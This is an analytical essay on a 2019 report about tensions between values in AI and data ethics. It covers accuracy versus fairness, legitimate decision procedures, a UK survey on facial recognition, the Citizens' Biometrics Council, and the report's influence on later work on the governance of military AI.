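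Smith and colleagues also describe how greater accuracy can make a tax less fair. Owners of expensive homes appeal against their valuations more often than owners of cheap ones. In Cook County, Illinois, they appeal at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest homes. A successful appeal may correct an error, but it shifts more of the tax burden to people who didn't appeal. The researchers add that trade-offs may be more common where valuations are already very good.

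On standard test datasets, however, accuracy and fairness often conflict. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) finds that many methods for making models fairer work well at low accuracy, but that fairness quickly declines as accuracy rises. The paper's new method slows this decline but does not stop it.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of fairness. A fair property tax is proportional to the home's value, so a perfectly accurate valuation is also perfectly fair. The work on test datasets uses demographic parity, which requires a model to give a favourable prediction to the same share of each group. If the groups' true rates differ, even a perfectly accurate model will fail that test. There is therefore no general answer to whether accuracy reduces fairness, which supports the report's advice to examine specific cases.

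### Two weak points in the scheme

The report is inconsistent about where conflicts come from. Whittlestone and colleagues first define tensions as conflicts that arise when people pursue values through technology, not conflicts between the values themselves. A few pages later they define a true dilemma as a conflict "inherent in the very nature of the values". Under the first definition, no tension could be a true dilemma. Even Antigone's dilemma isn't inherent in the values, since burying her brother conflicts with obeying the king only because this king has forbidden it. The two measures of fairness also conflict only when the groups' rates differ.

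The line between dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas is also unclear. The report calls a dilemma false if people could spend more time and money on finding a solution, or wait for better technology, but it proposes the same remedies for dilemmas in practice. The difference seems to be whether anything forces people to act now, so a company could turn a false dilemma into a practical one by setting a deadline. It would be clearer to call a dilemma false only if an option that serves both values already exists, as the three-rule model does for COMPAS.

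The companion paper's simpler scheme avoids both problems because it defines a strict trade-off by what is possible in a situation. Smith and colleagues use a similar idea from economics, the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options where improving one measure means worsening another. Most of the counties with significant changes were below the frontier, so they could improve both accuracy and fairness. An institution on the frontier has to choose between the two, though research may later move the frontier outwards. The approach works well for measurable values but helps less with dignity or solidarity.

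### Who gets to decide?

Another objection is that talk of balancing values hides who has the power to balance them. The hospital in the report's example trades its patients' data for software because it is short of money. With a larger budget, it could pay for the software instead. Describing its problem as a tension between good services and informational autonomy takes the budget as given, and the patients affected had no say in either the budget or the deal.

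*From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a later paper by Nyrup (2021), who co-wrote the report, discusses related criticisms of digital ethics. One concerns an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their needs, and so underestimated the needs of black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. Ruha Benjamin argued that calling this "algorithmic bias" makes it sound like a technical fault and hides the racism that produced it. Leila Marie Hampton warned that analysing technologies in terms such as "fairness" and "transparency", without looking at wider politics, can help legitimise unjust institutions.

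Whittlestone and colleagues say that automation can shift power and political influence as well as money, and they describe protest and contestation as unavoidable. They see public engagement as only one part of a more complex political process, and call for legitimate institutions to help communities deal with tensions. But they don't explain who would convene a deliberation or what would make a company act on the result.

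Nyrup gives a fuller account of legitimacy, using an approach to rationing healthcare that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed. It separates whether a decision is right from whether it is legitimate. For example, someone may think that a jury reached the wrong verdict but accept it because the trial was fair. People who disagree about privacy might similarly accept a decision if they agree on how to make it. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions:

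- **Publicity:** The reasons for the decision are open to the public.
- **Relevance:** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- **Enforcement:** Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Individual consent can't settle conflicts between values when a technology affects a whole population, because one person's refusal could deprive everyone else of a large benefit. A simple majority vote can't settle them either. Nyrup argues that a fair procedure has to respond to people's good reasons for objecting, even if it doesn't always follow them. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, for example, gay activists initially opposed reporting infections by name because they had good reason to fear discrimination.

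Under these conditions, a court that used a reoffending score would have to publish its reasons for preferring one measure of fairness to another, and defendants could contest those reasons. To answer the objection about power, Nyrup considers adding requirements to include everyone affected, to reduce differences in power between them and the decision-makers, and to ask whether the technology addresses the right problem. Legislators could require technology companies to set up bodies that work this way, although Nyrup leaves the details to future research.

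## What research did the report ask for, and what influence has it had?

Whittlestone and colleagues ended the report with about 60 questions for researchers. Some concern the meaning of key terms or how to resolve tensions, but more than half are empirical questions about what technologies based on algorithms, data and AI can do, how people use them and with what effects, and what different publics want. The authors didn't rank the questions.

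### What can the technology do?

One question is how far organisations can analyse personal data in aggregate while protecting each person's privacy. The authors point to a method called differential privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. Someone who knows the condition of every patient but one can work out the last patient's condition from the total. If the hospital first adds a small random number to the total, the figure is still useful but no longer reveals whether that patient has diabetes. In general, adding or removing one person's record should barely change the result. This limits the risk to each person but doesn't remove it. If such methods improve, health services will less often have to choose between useful data and privacy.

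Another question is whether personalised messages can substantially change people's attitudes or behaviour. The authors doubted that many of the claims about Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters by personality would survive technical scrutiny. A personalised message may persuade people for reasons unrelated to the personalisation, so researchers have to compare it with an equally good message that everyone receives.

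The answers also depend on the setting. The health department in the report's example needs to know how much less accurate an explainable model would be, how harmful a wrong diagnosis would be, whether doctors can check the software's reliability in some other way, and how often they have to explain its results to patients. The authors recommended surveying many experts on technical points, because one researcher's view of the state of the art may be unusual.

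### How do people use it, and with what effects?

Debates about AI ethics relied heavily on journalists' investigations and hypothetical scenarios. The report recognised the value of both, but it was unclear how typical the cases were, so people might overestimate some harms and miss others. The report called for research into, for example, how often decisions informed by algorithms treat social groups differently. It suggested mapping how each sector uses the technology, but warned that some companies and public bodies would probably refuse to disclose this.

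They also wanted to know what causes the effects. Their main example is a cycle of injustice in which courts that rely on racially biased historical data may keep people of colour in prison for longer, which deepens the inequality that produced the data. Films and news reports can add to the problem because they tend to portray the creators of AI as men, which may discourage women from applying for jobs in the industry and employers from hiring them. If the cycle works like this, correcting a dataset will not remove most of its causes.

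### What do different publics want?

The report called for research on when people support the use of their personal data to make services more efficient, and on how their support depends on which data is used, who uses it, for what purpose, and which group of people is asked. The authors thought people could judge a technology's effect on their lives without fully understanding how it works.

A survey can quickly record what thousands of people think, but many of them may know little about the subject. For trade-offs, the report particularly recommended citizens' forums, a form of public deliberation. It warned that any such exercise captures opinion at only one moment, because views on matters such as privacy might harden or fade within a few years.

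The roadmap left radical change out of its own review but welcomed research on it by others. It suggested, for example, studying what these technologies would look like if nobody developed them mainly for profit or geopolitical advantage.

### The hypothetical assistant today

Ordinary chatbots can now translate languages, answer scientific questions and produce art on request, like the hypothetical assistant in the report. In 2019 the authors had to ask whether automating such tasks was feasible. It now is, so the remaining questions are what effects automating them has and what people want.

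In the report's scenario, people lose skills and culture becomes more uniform, but either could happen without the other. For example, translators might become less fluent while readers gain access to a wider range of foreign books.

To find out whether people lose skills, researchers need to measure how well people work without the assistant, before and after they come to rely on it. Measuring their work with the assistant would mostly show how good the assistant is. Even a proven loss of skill might not matter much if the task was tedious. The report therefore asked which skills people should always keep, and suggested that the answer would vary with age and culture.

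### Did the report influence its funder?

The Nuffield Foundation meant the report to inform its own research grants and the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute. This is the best evidence of the report's influence, but it doesn't show what the foundation later did.

In March 2019, a month after the report came out, the foundation's chief executive, Tim Gardam, adopted its argument in a speech to the British Computer Society. In *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, Gardam (2019) compared the roadmap to sixteenth-century maps whose coastlines fade into unknown territory and sea monsters. He agreed that people must define the key concepts before negotiating the tensions between values. Otherwise, he said, those with conflicting interests would use words such as "consent" and "bias" differently and talk past each other. He added that data scientists like to fix problems, but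 some questions have no right answer, "only competing values".

His examples closely follow the report's four tensions, except that he set convenience against losing control of information about yourself, while the report sets it against self-actualisation. He also put more emphasis on power. He complained that technology companies keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves, and he wanted research to start with how technologies affect different groups in society.

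The speech is good evidence that the report affected how its funder described the problem, but weaker evidence that the report changed the funder's views, because the institute's 2018 prospectus had already mentioned ambiguous terms and trade-offs.

The foundation later funded several projects that fit the agenda. *Living with data* (2019–2022) studied people's knowledge and perceptions of how organisations use data, and a project on fairness in the digital welfare state began in 2022. However, the agenda's 60 questions are broad enough to fit almost any project on data and society, so a matching topic is weak evidence that the report influenced the funding. The foundation may also have chosen the earliest projects before it received the report.

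In 2024 the foundation funded a similar exercise. According to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Just outcomes* (2025), four workshops brought together people from different disciplines to discuss how AI could serve the common good and to find gaps in the research agenda. The Ada Lovelace Institute also contributed to the workshops. Policy needs guided the new exercise, whereas the 2019 roadmap started from concepts and values.

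### The survey on facial recognition

In his speech Gardam called facial recognition "the latest Rubicon", and it became the subject of some of the institute's first major work. In July 2019 the polling company YouGov asked 4,109 adults in the UK about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) reports how many people would permit each use if appropriate safeguards were in place:

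| Use of facial recognition | Would permit it |
|---|---|
| Police, in criminal investigations | 70% |
| Unlocking a smartphone | 54% |
| Airports, in place of a passport | 50% |
| Police, in day-to-day work | 49% |
| Supermarkets, to track shoppers' behaviour | 7% |
| Schools, to monitor pupils' expressions and behaviour | 6% |
| Employers, to assess job candidates' personality and mood | 4% |

This partly answers the report's question about personal data. The technology is much the same in each case, but support ranges from 4% to 70% depending on who uses it and why. Distrust of companies explains part of the gap. Of the 77% who were uncomfortable with shops tracking customers, 70% said they didn't trust the companies to use the technology ethically.

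Among respondents from ethnic minorities, 56% wanted the public to be able to consent or opt out, compared with 46% of all respondents. On police use, 61% were comfortable, compared with 67% of all respondents. Only 236 people from ethnic minorities took part, so the margin of error for their answers is at least six percentage points. The difference on consent is therefore fairly convincing, but the difference on police use could be due to chance.

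The survey has two other weaknesses as a guide to trade-offs. Only 53% of respondents said they knew anything about facial recognition, so many of the answers were first impressions. Some questions also assumed the benefit, such as the one in which 71% agreed that the police should be able to use the technology in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime". The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that British police trials had reported more than 90% incorrect matches, so the police might not have been able to offer the trade-off that respondents accepted.

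The survey does not cite the 2019 report among its 50 references. The institute also had other reasons to choose the subject, since police trials in London and Wales had already caused an outcry and a legal challenge, so the survey is best treated as parallel work rather than a result of the report.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The institute followed the survey with the kind of public deliberation that the report had recommended. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes how 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas spent 60 hours in workshops between February and October 2020. They discussed technologies that identify people by their faces, voices or fingerprints, and questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. They had to finish online because of the pandemic. The organisers held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities,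 disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, whose views helped set the agenda and who later commented on the findings.

The council members saw benefits in the technology, such as preventing fraud, and did not think that sweeping bans would solve the problem. They asked for three things:

- **New legislation:** The law should cover all uses of biometric technology, including those by private companies.
- **A single independent regulator:** It should be able to investigate complaints and punish organisations that break the rules.
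- **Minimum standards:** Developers should reduce errors before they release a system, not afterwards. Outside the public sector, people should be able to refuse to take part and still get the same service.

These recommendations partly fill a gap in the report, which didn't explain what would make a company act on the result of a deliberation. The council called for law and enforcement. But a council of this kind can only advise, so Parliament would still have to pass the law. The institute also worried that a new regulator might add to the confusion, and preferred to give an existing commissioner more power.

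Peppin doesn't cite the 2019 report in any of the document's 36 notes. However, Reema Patel and Imogen Parker, who contributed to the document, and Hetan Shah, who reviewed it, had all reviewed the 2019 report before it was published. They therefore knew its case for deliberation, but it may not have persuaded them. The foundation had set up the institute partly to run public deliberations, so the institute would probably have organised one without the report.

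The council influenced policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that the council's views "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do" with biometric recognition. Two of the regulator's staff had spoken to the council, and one sat on the group that oversaw it. The regulator's statement is direct evidence of the institute's influence, but it only weakly connects that influence to the report. The regulator also doesn't say which parts of the guidance changed as a result.

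### Did the report influence other researchers?

Cambridge submitted the report by Whittlestone and colleagues under philosophy in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. The submission shows that the university thought well of the report, but it isn't evidence that other people used it.

The companion paper has had a clearer influence on later research. Two articles on military AI, by the same three researchers in Oxford and London, cite it for the claim that principles conflict in particular cases and can't themselves determine the right balance. Neither article cites the report. The paper may be easier to cite, because it is short, appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference and contains the full argument about principles.

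Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, start from this problem and propose a method for solving it. They want an independent ethics board to interpret the principles that a defence ministry has adopted. Its members would include experts, the armed forces, technology companies, and organisations such as the Red Cross that can speak for civilians. The board would work in three steps:

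1. **Divide the system's life into stages**, from procurement to retirement, and identify the risks at each stage and who is responsible for them.
2. **Turn each principle into requirements** by asking what the principle is meant to protect, much as some judges interpret a constitution. For example, before a system moves from procurement to design, the ministry might need an analysis of its ethical risks, a comparison of its costs and benefits, and a procedure that lets people override it.
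3. **Balance the principles** by deciding which one takes priority under which conditions.

The third step uses an idea from constitutional law. The board decides under which conditions each of two principles prevails, rather than ranking them once and for all. Suppose a supplier won't reveal how its system works, so nobody can tell who is to blame for a mistake. The board might tolerate some secrecy in software that manages supplies, but almost none in a system used in combat, where a mistake could kill people.

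In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues had called for ways to resolve tensions in particular cases. Taddeo and colleagues develop this argument by specifying who should decide, when and on what grounds. They take the problem from the companion paper, but their solution comes from legal theory and from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair rules are those whose effects everyone concerned could accept after a rational discussion.

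Armed forces, arms suppliers and humanitarian organisations are unlikely always to reach such an agreement. The ministry's principles also require respect for the targets of military action, but the board's minimum membership includes nobody to represent enemy soldiers. The example requirements are hypothetical, because no such board has produced them. The UK's defence research programme funded the work, and Taddeo sits on the defence ministry's ethics advisory board. The group is therefore well placed to see the practical problems, but it is also connected to the institution it advises.

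The other article, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024), examines what defence organisations already do. It finds that the US Department of Defense's guidelines don't explain how to deal with conflicts between principles, which leaves staff who may have no training in ethics to settle them. A separate set of American guidelines includes a question about whether a team has identified all the "stakeholders", but gives no criteria for deciding who counts as one.

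Blanchard and colleagues also argue that choosing what to measure can settle an ethical question without anyone noticing. If auditors rely only on numbers, developers may comply superficially. Adding qualitative evidence can help auditors tell whether an apparent conflict comes from misapplying the principles or from a deeper moral dilemma that people need to discuss. The report draws a similar distinction between false and true dilemmas, although the article doesn't attribute the idea to it.
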